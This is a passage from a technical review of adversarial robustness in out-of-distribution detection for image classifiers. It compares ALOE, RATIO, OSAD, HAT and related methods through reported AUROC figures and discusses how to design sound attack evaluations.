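ALOE has the same problem with its ID images. Its accuracy fell from 93.9% to 84.0%, so the threshold can't be above 0.5 either. Its FPR95 is much lower, probably because the attack could no longer raise the outliers' scores as far.

The results on German traffic signs, the third ID dataset, fit the same explanation. The ID-only network lost two points of accuracy under attack (99.2% to 97.1%), which doesn't force the threshold down. Its FPR95 under attack was 18% and its AUROC was 0.948, compared with 98% and 0.733 for ordinary training and 0.7% and 0.990 for ALOE. Adversarial training on ID images alone seems to give the most robustness when the classification task is so easy that hardly any ID images are near a boundary.

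Chen and colleagues also report results for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 3/255 and 4/255. The ID-only network's AUROC fell to 0.560, 0.499 and 0.480, and ALOE's to 0.833, 0.735 and 0.755. A larger budget cannot hurt an ideal attacker of a fixed network, so ALOE's small rise at 4/255 suggests that they retrained for each budget or that the attack was imperfect. They ran every experiment once, which makes differences of a few hundredths hard to interpret. The larger decline is clear, and by 3/255 the ID-only detector was no better than a constant score. Researchers retested ALOE at the more usual 8/255 in 2022.

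Chen and colleagues attacked a Mahalanobis detector only on the ordinary backbone, where its AUROC fell from 0.885 to 0.325 at 1/255. On the ID-only network they report only MSP, the score with at least a partial guarantee on ID images. The experiment therefore did not test energy or feature distances on a robust backbone.

### RATIO

*Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (Augustin, Meinke and Hein, 2020) introduced RATIO (Robustness via Adversarial Training on In- and Out-distribution). They wanted a classifier whose confidence rises only when an image visibly acquires features of the class, so that one can explain a decision by showing what would have to change. This led them to nearly the same loss as ALOE's, with the same two terms, but RATIO measures perturbations by their Euclidean length and gives each term its own budget. On CIFAR, the budget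 is 0.25 or 0.5 for ID images and 1.0 for outliers.

Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by 1/255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 0.22, and changing them all by 4/255 gives a length of 0.87. The outlier budget of 1.0 therefore includes every perturbation that Chen and colleagues' attacker could apply to an outlier, even at 4/255, and also allows larger changes to fewer pixels. It does not include every perturbation at 8/255, which can be as long as 1.74.

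Augustin and colleagues also attacked harder, with 100 steps of a refined form of PGD and five random restarts, directly maximising MSP. But they attacked only the outliers (the Out setting). They call the resulting AUROC the worst case, although a better attack could lower it further. On CIFAR-10, averaged over several outlier datasets, they found:

| Training (budget for ID images) | Clean AUROC | Worst-case AUROC | Mean MSP on clean outliers |
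|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.942 | 0.016 | 0.62 |
| Clean ID, clean outliers | 0.965 | 0.087 | 0.32 |
| Perturbed ID only (0.25) | 0.927 | 0.420 | 0.55 |
| Perturbed ID only (0.5) | 0.889 | 0.574 | 0.56 |
| Clean ID, perturbed outliers | 0.947 | 0.819 | 0.39 |
| RATIO (0.25) | 0.950 | 0.843 | 0.34 |
| RATIO (0.5) | 0.956 | 0.836 | 0.32 |

Within ID-only training, there is a direct trade between clean and attacked detection: doubling the budget gained 0.15 in the worst case and cost 0.04 on clean images. RATIO had no such cost, and its clean AUROC was higher than the ordinary network's. The pattern was similar on the other datasets:

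| ID data | Ordinary, clean / worst case | ID-only, clean / worst case | RATIO, clean / worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.969 / 0.085 | 0.910 / 0.511 | 0.998 / 0.975 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.840 / 0.004 | 0.756 / 0.299 | 0.870 / 0.555 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.927 / 0.000 | 0.843 / 0.375 | 0.972 / 0.909 |

(These rows use the larger of the two ID budgets. Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet grouped into broad classes. Its images are bigger, so the budgets there are 3.5 for ID images and 7.0 for outliers.)

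ID-only training did not consistently reduce confidence on unperturbed outliers. The mean MSP fell from 0.62 to 0.56 on CIFAR-10, but rose from 0.62 to 0.67 on SVHN and from 0.68 to 0.75 on restricted ImageNet. RATIO's means were 0.12 on SVHN and 0.34 on restricted ImageNet. Augustin and colleagues had first rescaled each network's logits so that its confidence matched its accuracy on ID images as closely as possible, so these figures are more comparable than raw confidences.

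One of their illustrations shows how quickly confidence can grow around an outlier. The ID-only network gives the original picture a probability of 0.26 of being a truck. A targeted attack raises this to 0.84 with a perturbation of length 0.5 and to 0.99 at 1.0. RATIO's network gives its highest probability, 0.13, to "cat". This rises to 0.20 and 0.34 at the same lengths and reaches 0.97 only at 2.0. The researchers chose this single picture, but it agrees with their averages, which show that the two kinds of network behave similarly around ID images and that RATIO's confidence grows more slowly around outliers.

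The gain from perturbing ID images or outliers depends on which is added first. Added to the ordinary network, perturbed ID images raise the worst-case AUROC on CIFAR-10 by 0.56, and perturbed outliers then add another 0.26. In the opposite order, perturbed outliers add 0.80 and perturbed ID images only 0.02. The 0.02 is approximate because the network with clean ID images and perturbed outliers was a smaller ResNet-18, after training failed on the ResNet-50 used for the others. Robust ID features therefore help a detector a lot on their own but add almost nothing once it has trained on perturbed outliers. The same holds on restricted ImageNet, where perturbed outliers alone gave 0.875 and RATIO gave 0.909.

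That training method, called ACET, is also relevant to the carry-over argument. It never perturbed an ID image, yet on CIFAR-10 the network classified 52% of ID images correctly under a classifier attack of length 0.5, compared with 0% for the ordinary network and 70% for the ID-only one. Augustin and colleagues think that training on perturbed outliers makes the network's confidence less sensitive to irrelevant details, in ID images as well as outliers. This is fairly good evidence that smoothness can spread from images perturbed in training to other images. But accuracy under attack was only 29% on SVHN and, at the larger budget, 6% on restricted ImageNet. How closely the training outliers resemble the ID images doesn't explain the difference, since the outliers for restricted ImageNet were photographs from the remaining ImageNet classes.

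### How much depends on the attack

Some of RATIO's advantage over ID-only training comes from a difference in attack budget rather than from the use of outliers. The test attack had length 1.0. RATIO had trained on outliers attacked at that length, while the ID-only networks had trained with budgets of at most 0.5. Augustin and colleagues report no ID-only network trained at 1.0. Judging from the change between budgets of 0.25 and 0.5, such a network might well do better under attack and worse on clean images.

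Training details also matter. Augustin and colleagues tested a published ID-only network with the same budget of 0.5 but milder data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as cropping). Its clean AUROC was 0.818, compared with 0.889 for their own network, and its worst-case AUROC was 0.485, compared with 0.574. The training recipe alone moved the worst-case result from just below chance (an AUROC of 0.5) to somewhat above it, so it would be unwise to read much into which side of chance a single ID-only network falls on.

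Chen and colleagues' figure of 0.667 for ID-only training on CIFAR-10 depends on the small budget, as their results at 3/255 and 4/255 show. The small loss of accuracy also depends on it. Adversarial training at 1/255 lowered their classifier's accuracy by one point, while Sehwag and colleagues' robust network, trained at 8/255, was eight points less accurate than its ordinary counterpart. The collapse of the ordinary detector doesn't depend on a small budget, since a larger one only helps the attacker.

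RATIO's high worst-case figures depend on the attacker leaving ID images alone. On CIFAR-10, a classifier attack with a perturbation of length 0.5 reduced the accuracy of the RATIO version with the larger ID budget from 91% to 73%. By the argument about tied classes, an attacker could lower the MSP of at least 18% of ID images to 0.5 or less, and a threshold that still accepted 95% of the perturbed ID images would have to be that low too. This matters if the detector must accept perturbed stop signs as well as reject perturbed outliers. The ID-only network's worst case was already 0.574 with clean ID images, so a small further drop would put it below chance.

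Perturbed outliers improved the AUROC under attack on every ID dataset in both papers, with one-sided and two-sided attacks and under both norms. However, both methods need a suitable collection of real outliers, and some later detectors generate their own instead.

At larger budgets, accepting a perturbed outlier may no longer be a clear mistake. Attacks on robust networks tend to add recognisable features, and Augustin and colleagues show pointed ears appearing for cats and antlers for deer. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, such features begin to appear at a perturbation length of about 1.0, and they doubt that robustness should be enforced beyond that length. If a perturbed picture has acquired antlers, high confidence in "deer" is at least partly reasonable. But they found that the ID-only network was often highly confident before any strong feature of the class was visible.

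## Attacks on the classifier and attacks on the detector

Chen and colleagues and Augustin and colleagues attacked the detection score. Other researchers perturbed images to change the predicted class and then measured the detector's performance, which can make a fragile detector look robust. The clearest example is *Open-set Adversarial Defense* (Shao, Perera and colleagues, 2020), which introduced open-set adversarial defence (OSAD) for outliers from left-out classes of the same dataset. OSAD is ID-only adversarial training with three additions meant to improve the features.

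### How OSAD works

An encoder $F$, a ResNet-18, turns a perturbed image $x^\star$ into features, and a single linear layer turns the features into class probabilities.

The first addition is a denoising layer after each of the encoder's four main blocks. Shao and colleagues observed that perturbations too faint to notice in the pixels produce noisy activations in parts of the image that have nothing to do with the object. The layer replaces the activation $m_i$ at each position with a weighted average over all positions $j$:

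$$g_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j w(m_i, m_j)\, m_j, \qquad N = \sum_j w(m_i, m_j).$$

The weight $w$ depends on how well the two activations match under a learned comparison. Noise that varies from place to place tends to average out, while patterns that recur across the image remain.

The second addition is a decoder $G$, which has to rebuild the clean image from the features of the perturbed one. This requires more descriptive features than separating the known classes does, which should make it easier to detect images that belong to none of those classes.

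The third is a rotation task. The training procedure turns each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, perturbs it to mislead a second classifier about the angle, and trains that classifier to name the angle $r$ anyway. This should make the encoder attend to shape and orientation. The total loss is

$$-\log p_y(x^\star) \;+\; \|x - G(F(x^\star))\|_2^2 \;-\; \log q_r(x_r^\star),$$

where $q_r$ is the probability given to the correct angle and $x_r^\star$ is the rotated and perturbed image. OpenMax comes in only at test time, when it supplies the detection score. The loss contains neither that score nor any outlier, so OSAD has no more of a guarantee on outliers than plain adversarial training has.

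*Open-set Adversarial Defense with Clean-Adversarial Mutual Learning* (Shao, Perera and colleagues, 2022) extended the method. Its new denoising layers learn which feature channels and image regions to suppress. A second, ordinary network learns from the clean images at the same time, and a penalty pulls the two networks' class probabilities together.

### The claimed robustness

Shao and colleagues trained on six of the ten classes of CIFAR-10 or SVHN and used the other four as outliers. For TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, they trained on 20 classes and used the other 180 as outliers. They perturbed both ID images and outliers with PGD and averaged the results over three random choices of classes. Every network in the table uses OpenMax for detection.

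| Network and test images | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 AUROC | SVHN AUROC | TinyImageNet AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, clean | 93% | 0.812 | 0.913 | 0.595 |
| Ordinary, attacked | 13% | 0.456 | 0.541 | 0.486 |
| Plain adversarial training, attacked | 72% | 0.688 | 0.653 | 0.566 |
| OSAD (2020), attacked | 74% | 0.707 | 0.716 | 0.583 |
| OSAD (2022), attacked | 76% | 0.744 | 0.745 | 0.599 |

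On CIFAR-10, plain adversarial training accounts for most of the recovery. It raises the ordinary network's AUROC under attack by 0.23, and the three additions from 2020 raise it by another 0.02, less than the variation between the random splits. The additions help more on SVHN. These figures do not measure robustness to an attack on the detector. If they did, ID-only training would look quite successful, because the 2022 version on CIFAR-10 loses only 0.07 compared with an ordinary network on clean images.

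But the attack raised the classification loss and ignored the OpenMax score, which is its weakness. For ID images, it pushed the network away from the true class. Outliers have no true class, so Shao and colleagues used the network's own prediction as the label. The attack's budget was not small. It took five steps of 0.01 each, so if pixel values run from 0 to 1, it could change a pixel by about 13/255.

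An attack that raises the loss on the predicted class lowers the network's confidence in that class, which at first makes an outlier easier to detect. Confidence rises again only if the attack has enough budget left to push another class's score well above the original's. An adversarially trained network resists such changes, so on some outliers the attack may only help the detector.

### The retest

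Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained OSAD on all ten CIFAR-10 classes with a perturbation budget of 8/255, using the newer denoising layers together with reconstruction and self-supervision. They attacked both the classifier and the detector, using other datasets as outliers.

| Attack aimed at | Classification accuracy | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier | 0.419 | 0.813 |
| The detector | 0.777 | 0.544 |

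The 0.544 equals their result for OSAD with OpenMax when the attacker perturbs only ID images, so that was presumably the setting here. Without an attack, the AUROC was 0.827. With the same budget, the classifier attack lowered it by 0.014 and the detector attack lowered it by 0.283.

The two attacks push the network towards different outputs. Suppose a network gives a picture of a cat a probability of 0.90 for "cat". A classifier attack might end with 0.85 for "dog" and 0.05 for "cat". The label is now wrong and the loss is 3.0, but MSP is still 0.85, so the detector still accepts the image. A detector attack on the same picture might end with 0.30 for "cat", 0.25 for "dog" and the rest spread over the other classes. The label is still right and the loss is only 1.2, but MSP has fallen to 0.30, so the detector rejects the image. OpenMax, which compares an image's activations with the class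 means, also tends to miss classifier attacks, because they tend to move the activations towards another class's mean, where they look in-distribution. A detector attack has to move the activations away from all the means.

In the retest, the classifier attack also missed perturbations that would have hurt an MSP detector. At least 35.8% of the ID images (0.777 minus 0.419) were classified correctly after the detector attack and incorrectly after the classifier attack. Both perturbed versions are within the budget, so by the argument about tied classes, each of these images has a permitted perturbation that gives an MSP of at most 0.5. Scoring only the endpoint of a classifier attack misses that perturbation.

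Azizmalayeri and colleagues also attacked each of four scores on the OSAD network directly. The CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, averaged over eight outlier datasets, were:

| Score on the OSAD network | Clean | In | Out | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.698 | 0.411 | 0.407 | 0.154 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.626 | 0.375 | 0.432 | 0.231 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.776 | 0.421 | 0.456 | 0.123 |
| OpenMax | 0.827 | 0.544 | 0.554 | 0.251 |

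When the attacker perturbs one group, only OpenMax stays above 0.5, and not by much. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, no score reaches 0.5 in any of the three attack settings, and MSP falls from 0.557 on clean images to 0.055 when the attacker perturbs both groups. It is also doubtful that OSAD's additions help, since plain adversarial training in the same study did slightly better with MSP in all four CIFAR-10 settings and slightly worse with OpenMax.

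These AUROCs aren't directly comparable with those of Shao and colleagues, who used left-out CIFAR-10 classes as outliers. The two attacks can be compared directly with each other because the network and the data are the same in both.

### Detecting perturbed ID images

Separate experiments test whether a post-hoc score can detect an attack on the classifier. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) evaluated 16 scores on ID test images perturbed to change the predicted class. The scores had to flag perturbed images and accept clean ones, and the test included no ordinary outliers. The perturbation budget was 8/255 on CIFAR and 4/255 on ImageNet.

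The backbones were a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50 and a Swin-T (a vision transformer). PGD changed each backbone's prediction on at least 99.8% of the images. Adversarially trained networks don't fail that completely at these attack budgets, so the backbones must have had ordinary training.

The AUROCs depended heavily on the attack. PGD keeps raising the loss for a set number of steps, while DeepFool searches for the smallest change that flips the label and stops once it flips.

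| Score | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, DeepFool | ImageNet (ResNet-50), PGD | ImageNet (ResNet-50), DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.436 | 0.869 | 0.041 | 0.608 |
| Energy | 0.396 | 0.847 | 0.001 | 0.638 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.692 | 0.858 | 0.557 | 0.581 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.845 | 0.796 | 0.9995 | 0.492 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.858 | 0.952 | 0.651 |

(The Swin-T results are left out because they match those for a 200-class version of ImageNet digit for digit, which suggests a copying error.)

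An AUROC of 0.001 for energy means that almost every perturbed image scored as more in-distribution than almost every clean one. This agrees with Mirza and colleagues' results for untargeted PGD on an ordinary network. Reversing the energy score would have caught nearly all of these images, but only because the attacker wasn't trying to control the score. DeepFool stops just past the boundary between two classes, where confidence is low, so MSP does far better against it on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the Mahalanobis distance is nearly perfect against PGD but no better than chance against DeepFool. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that all 16 scores are inadequate, though the two Mahalanobis scores had partial success.

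A good result in the experiment of Lorenz and colleagues is weak evidence of robustness to detector attacks and may even be evidence against it. A score that no permitted perturbation can change would be ideal against such attacks. It would still flag every outlier it flagged before perturbation and still accept the ID images it accepted, as a detector in a car should with a perturbed stop sign. But it would get exactly 0.5 in this experiment, because each perturbed image would have the same score as its clean original. The Mahalanobis score gets 0.9995 on ImageNet because a perturbation of 4/255 changes it greatly. That sensitivity is useful for catching tampering, but it also gives an attacker a way to have legitimate images rejected.

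An attacker who wants the detector to accept an outlier starts with an image it already rejects and has to raise the score. An attacker who perturbs an ID image to change its label starts with an image the detector accepts and only has to avoid lowering the score too far. Success at one task doesn't imply success at the other, and an experiment without outliers can't test the first.

Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, combined three signals to detect perturbed ID images. One is a version of energy that first subtracts the average ID logit for each class. Another estimates how fragile the prediction is. It takes the margin $\Delta$ between the largest logit and the average of the next four, and computes

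$$d^2 = \frac{\Delta^2}{\|\nabla_h \Delta\|_2^2},$$

where $h$ is a late layer's features. This approximates the squared distance in feature space at which the margin would vanish, and a small value suggests an outlier. The third signal measures how much the class probabilities change when the image is mirrored or slightly cropped. TriScore puts the signals on a common scale using ID images and gives more weight to whichever is most unusual for the image in question.

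Gursoy and Mansard tested TriScore on four ordinary ImageNet backbones with ten classifier attacks, most of them at 4/255. TriScore had the highest mean AUROC of the 16 methods on every backbone, from 0.621 on a ResNet-50 to 0.720 on a RegNet (another convolutional network). Its margins over the next best method were small, between 0.005 and 0.017, and its AUROCs are modest for attacks that ignore the detector. They state that TriScore is not robust to an attacker who targets it. Images perturbed against TriScore also evaded several other scores that the attack had not used, including MSP and energy.

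Neither study used an adversarially trained backbone. On such a network, the scores of clean and attacked ID images would presumably be closer together, as the energies were in the robust networks of Mirza and colleagues. The attack would then be harder to detect because it would change the score less.

### What a sound test needs

A robustness test has to attack the exact score that the detector compares with its threshold, including any correction such as OpenMax's or any weighting such as TriScore's. It should also keep the most damaging version of each image found at any step of the attack. If part of the detector has no usable gradient, the attacker can compute the gradient through a smooth approximation of that part and still measure the result on the real detector. Lorenz and colleagues warn that this technique easily defeats detectors that can be differentiated approximately. It would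 also be the obvious way to attack the randomised or non-differentiable version of TriScore that Gursoy and Mansard suggest as future work.

The attack also needs enough steps. Azizmalayeri and colleagues varied the number from 1 to 100 and found that ten were enough for OSAD, while their own detector needed 50. They started each attack from one random point. Using several starting points and keeping the worst outcome for each image would take only more computing time and could lower the results further. They also ran AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, on their own detector, and the CIFAR-10 AUROC was at most 0.005 lower than under 100-step PGD. They report no such check for OSAD, so its 0.544 is best read as an upper limit.

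More attack steps don't help if the gradient is misleading. Some defences leave the network as vulnerable as before but make its gradients useless for finding the weak points. A tester can expose this with a transferred attack, by computing perturbations on a different network, applying them to the one under test, and comparing the damage with that of a direct attack. The direct attack has more information, so it should do more harm unless its gradients are misleading.

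OSAD fails this check in one case, with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of the full budget, here 0.3. Shao and colleagues used both FGSM and PGD to train and test networks. On CIFAR-10, the 2022 version had an accuracy of 93% and an AUROC of 0.821 under direct FGSM, but 83% and 0.749 when the perturbations came from another network. With PGD, the direct attack was stronger, as expected (0.744 direct, 0.768 transferred).

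The TinyImageNet results under FGSM look suspicious for a related reason. OSAD correctly classified 81% of the attacked images, while the ordinary network correctly classified 57% of the clean ones. Shao and colleagues attributed a similar gap in 2020 to overfitting by the ordinary network, which had only 500 training images per class. Overfitting may explain part of the gap, but a single large step computed from the true label also leaves a regular trace of that label in the image, and a network trained on such images can learn to use the trace to classify them.

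Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked their detector with FGSM perturbations transferred from seven other detectors. When both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs were perturbed, its AUROC was never below 0.865, compared with 0.693 under the direct attack. They found no sign of gradient masking in this test, since the transferred attacks were weaker than the direct one.

Every AUROC should be reported with the perturbation budget, its norm and the attack setting. For example, the OSAD network with OpenMax has an AUROC of 0.699 if the attacker perturbs only outliers by up to 4/255, and 0.251 if the attacker perturbs both inliers and outliers by up to 8/255.

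## Four scores on adversarially trained CIFAR classifiers, 2022

Azizmalayeri and colleagues retested OSAD as part of a larger comparison, in which they attacked four post-hoc scores on each classifier: MSP, the Mahalanobis distance, the relative Mahalanobis distance and OpenMax. Two of the classifiers were adversarially trained on ID data alone, without OSAD-style additions, so their results are the most direct evidence of how much robust features help by themselves.

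The in-distribution data were CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Each AUROC is an average over eight outlier datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), TinyImageNet, three scene datasets (Places365, LSUN and iSUN), birds, flowers, and small objects (COIL-100). The perturbation budget was 8/255 in training and testing. The test attack was PGD on the detector, with ten steps from one random starting point.

### Standard adversarial training and HAT

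One of the two backbones used standard adversarial training (AT). The other used helper-based adversarial training (HAT), which Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli introduced in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off* (2022). They found that adversarial training moves the decision boundary further from the images than necessary along certain adversarial directions, and that this lowers accuracy.

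HAT adds a third term to the TRADES loss, whose second term keeps the output probabilities steady under perturbation:

$$L(x,y) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big) \;+\; \gamma\, L(x+2\delta,\, \tilde y).$$

Here $L$ is the cross-entropy, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The training procedure finds the perturbation $\delta$ within the budget that changes the output most, then doubles it to get the helper image $x+2\delta$. The helper's label $\tilde y$ is the class that an ordinary, non-robust network predicts for $x+\delta$, and it is often wrong.

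Suppose the ordinary network labels a perturbed cat "dog". HAT trains the robust network to keep its output for the cat steady when the perturbation is up to 8 brightness levels, and to predict "dog" at 16. This encourages a boundary between the two. Plain adversarial training might have put it much further out.

HAT never uses outliers. It could still help a detector, because a smaller region around each class leaves less room for the detector to accept outliers by mistake. But the third term trains the network to be confident in another class at the helper image, so that term doesn't directly lower MSP outside the known classes.

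HAT also differs from AT in using the TRADES penalty, not just the helper term. The penalty depends on all the output probabilities, whereas AT's cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability of the true class. A detector attack can exploit changes in any of these probabilities, so the TRADES penalty may matter as much as the helper term.

### Results at 8/255

On CIFAR-10, the AUROCs were:

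| Backbone and score | Clean | In | Out | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT, MSP | 0.735 | 0.462 | 0.442 | 0.174 |
| AT, Mahalanobis | 0.771 | 0.429 | 0.527 | 0.232 |
| AT, relative Mahalanobis | 0.836 | 0.436 | 0.523 | 0.151 |
| AT, OpenMax | 0.805 | 0.468 | 0.508 | 0.208 |
| HAT, MSP | 0.770 | 0.560 | 0.548 | 0.325 |
| HAT, Mahalanobis | 0.789 | 0.572 | 0.586 | 0.369 |
| HAT, relative Mahalanobis | 0.878 | 0.602 | 0.606 | 0.258 |
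| HAT, OpenMax | 0.821 | 0.613 | 0.648 | 0.415 |

When the attacker perturbs only one group, AT is close to chance and HAT is somewhat above it. Every score on both backbones is below 0.5 when the attacker perturbs both groups.

HAT with OpenMax is the best combination under attack, but its AUROC of 0.648 is too low to be useful protection. Azizmalayeri and colleagues report only AUROC, but the ID-only network of Chen and colleagues, which had a similar AUROC of 0.667 under attack, had an FPR95 of 98%.

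CIFAR-100 was harder for almost every combination:

| Backbone and score | Clean | In | Out | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT, MSP | 0.603 | 0.324 | 0.250 | 0.085 |
| AT, Mahalanobis | 0.649 | 0.278 | 0.357 | 0.108 |
| AT, relative Mahalanobis | 0.700 | 0.366 | 0.363 | 0.136 |
| AT, OpenMax | 0.650 | 0.319 | 0.350 | 0.132 |
| HAT, MSP | 0.612 | 0.393 | 0.335 | 0.176 |
| HAT, Mahalanobis | 0.810 | 0.587 | 0.603 | 0.363 |
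| HAT, relative Mahalanobis | 0.730 | 0.443 | 0.416 | 0.191 |
| HAT, OpenMax | 0.703 | 0.462 | 0.462 | 0.263 |

Only HAT with the Mahalanobis distance keeps an average AUROC above 0.5 under one-sided attacks, and handwritten digits raise its average. In Azizmalayeri and colleagues' results for each outlier set, it separates CIFAR-100 from digits with an AUROC of 0.943 even when the attacker perturbs both. Its averages over the other seven sets are 0.784 without an attack, 0.533 under In, 0.548 under Out and 0.280 under Both. With CIFAR-10 images as outliers, which resemble CIFAR-100 images much more closely than digits do, its AUROC is 0.540 without an attack and 0.108 under Both.

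Digits are also the reason AT with OpenMax is above 0.5 for Out on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC is 0.729 on digits and averages 0.477 on the rest.

A further experiment used the 200 classes of TinyImageNet as ID data and an attack budget of only 4/255. AT's clean AUROC was between 0.397 and 0.557, so it had little or no ability to detect OOD data even without an attack. HAT did better, at 0.563 to 0.710, but none of its scores reached 0.5 under any attack. Robust classification is also weak on this dataset, with less than 20% accuracy under attack at 8/255.

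### How much outliers move compared with ID images

These tables also provide a rough test of whether robustness carries over to outliers. If an attack lowered every ID score by some amount $c$, AUROC would fall exactly as far as if it had raised every outlier score by $c$, because only the differences between scores matter. So if outliers were much easier to move than ID images, the Out attack should cost much more AUROC than the In attack. On CIFAR-10, the losses relative to clean AUROC were:

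| Score | AT, In | AT, Out | HAT, In | HAT, Out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.273 | 0.293 | 0.210 | 0.222 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.342 | 0.244 | 0.217 | 0.203 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.276 | 0.272 |
| OpenMax | 0.337 | 0.297 | 0.208 | 0.173 |

Attacking the outliers did less damage than attacking the ID images in six of the eight comparisons. The outliers' scores were no easier to move than those of ID images, even though training had never perturbed an outlier, and this supports the carry-over argument. The test is only approximate, since real attacks don't move every score by the same amount.

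On CIFAR-10, only MSP lost more under the Out attack than under the In attack, by margins small enough to be due to chance. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, MSP lost clearly more under Out than under In (0.353 against 0.279 on AT, and 0.277 against 0.219 on HAT). The relative Mahalanobis distance also lost more under Out, but only by 0.003 on AT and 0.027 on HAT. MSP's greater weakness on outliers fits the derivation of its lower bound, which covers only ID images.

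The results at 4/255 support the same conclusion. If the scores of ID images and outliers move equally far and in proportion to the budget, perturbing both groups at 4/255 should do the same damage as perturbing one at 8/255. For HAT on CIFAR-10, the damage is nearly the same. OpenMax gets 0.633 under Both at 4/255, compared with 0.613 (In) and 0.648 (Out) at 8/255, and the Mahalanobis distance gets 0.579, compared with 0.572 and 0.586. This agrees with Azizmalayeri and colleagues' remark that attacking both groups effectively doubles the budget.

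So the ID-only detectors seem to fail because perturbations of 8/255 move the scores of both in-distribution images and outliers too far for the gap that adversarial training leaves between them, not because outliers are especially vulnerable. At 4/255, all four HAT scores on CIFAR-10 stay above 0.5 under Both (0.541 to 0.633), while the AT scores are between 0.394 and 0.489.

### Choosing a score

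On both backbones, the relative Mahalanobis distance is the best of the four scores on clean CIFAR-10 images and the worst under Both. Between the clean setting and Both on HAT, the plain distance loses 0.420 and the relative distance 0.620. There was some reason to expect the relative distance to lose less, since subtracting the class-independent distance should cancel movements in directions without class information. Perhaps an attacker uses the directions that do carry class information. The subtraction also removes much of the ordinary variation in the score, so a given movement may change the ranking more.

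OpenMax does best under attack on CIFAR-10 with HAT, but the Mahalanobis distance does best on CIFAR-100. Designers can't rely on clean AUROC to choose a score, because with HAT on CIFAR-10, the relative distance beats OpenMax by 0.057 on clean images but trails it by 0.157 under the Both attack.

MSP is the only score with even a partial guarantee, but it's mediocre in practice. On HAT, it has the lowest AUROC of the four scores in the clean, In and Out settings on both datasets. The guarantee doesn't help much if the scores for clean in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs already overlap too much.

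### ALOE at 8/255

Azizmalayeri and colleagues also retested ALOE, which trains on perturbed ID images and perturbed outliers, and a version of ALOE that uses clean outliers. The CIFAR-10 results below show the four MSP settings first, then the Both setting for the other scores.

| Training | MSP, clean | MSP, In | MSP, Out | MSP, Both | Mahalanobis, Both | Relative Mahalanobis, Both | OpenMax, Both |
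|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT (ID only) | 0.735 | 0.462 | 0.442 | 0.174 | 0.232 | 0.151 | 0.208 |
| Perturbed ID, clean outliers | 0.780 | 0.544 | 0.527 | 0.285 | 0.215 | 0.075 | 0.298 |
| ALOE | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 | 0.132 | 0.022 | 0.261 |
| HAT (ID only) | 0.770 | 0.560 | 0.548 | 0.325 | 0.369 | 0.258 | 0.415 |

With MSP, switching from AT to ALOE raised the AUROC under the Both attack by 0.113, while switching from AT to HAT, which trains without outliers, raised it by 0.151. Changing the ID-only recipe therefore raised the AUROC more here than adding perturbed outliers did. HAT is also slightly ahead of ALOE when the attacker perturbs only outliers, even though ALOE's extra term is meant for that case. ALOE is clearly better on clean images and under the In attack.

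Perturbing the training outliers hardly changed the result under Both, which was 0.285 with clean outliers and 0.287 with perturbed ones. Chen and colleagues had found a gain of 0.129 from the same change at 1/255. At equal test budgets, ALOE also compared less favorably with ID-only training in Azizmalayeri and colleagues' results than in Chen and colleagues'. At 4/255 under Both, Chen and colleagues reported 0.755 for ALOE and 0.480 for ID-only training, while Azizmalayeri and colleagues got 0.373 and 0.394.

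The choice of test outliers may explain some of this. At 8/255 under Both, ALOE with MSP gets 0.516 on LSUN and 0.504 on iSUN, but only 0.193 to 0.228 on the other six sets. Four of the six outlier sets in Chen and colleagues' experiments consisted of scenes. The choice of outliers can't explain all of it, since Places365 also consists of scenes and ALOE gets 0.228 on it.

The training outliers may also have differed. Azizmalayeri and colleagues name food photographs as their outlier training set, but they also say they trained the earlier methods according to the original guidelines, which for ALOE would mean small web pictures. ALOE's bound covers only outliers like those it was trained on, and food photographs would presumably be a narrow set.

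Under Both, the two Mahalanobis scores did worse on ALOE than on AT. The relative distance fell to 0.022 on ALOE, about the same as on the undefended transformer (0.025). ALOE's outlier term constrains the softmax outputs but leaves the other feature directions free, so there is no reason to expect it to make the distances steadier, but this doesn't explain why they became less steady. ALOE wasn't consistently worse, since on CIFAR-100 the plain distance under Both was 0.264 on ALOE and 0.108 on AT. HAT again did better than either, at 0.363.

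*HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) reports that the HAT network in ATD, Azizmalayeri and colleagues' own detector, was trained on extra images. A classifier had picked these from 80 Million Tiny Images and labelled them with the CIFAR classes. Such data considerably improve both clean and robust accuracy. If the HAT rows above come from the same network, AT and HAT differ in their data as well as their loss, which makes it harder to credit HAT's recipe.

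### The missing ordinary classifier

The drop in clean detection performance from adversarial training should be measured against an ordinary classifier with the same architecture and training data. Azizmalayeri and colleagues include no such classifier in the main results or the appendix. Their undefended detectors are a vision transformer and OpenGAN, which trains a discriminator to separate ID images from generated fakes.

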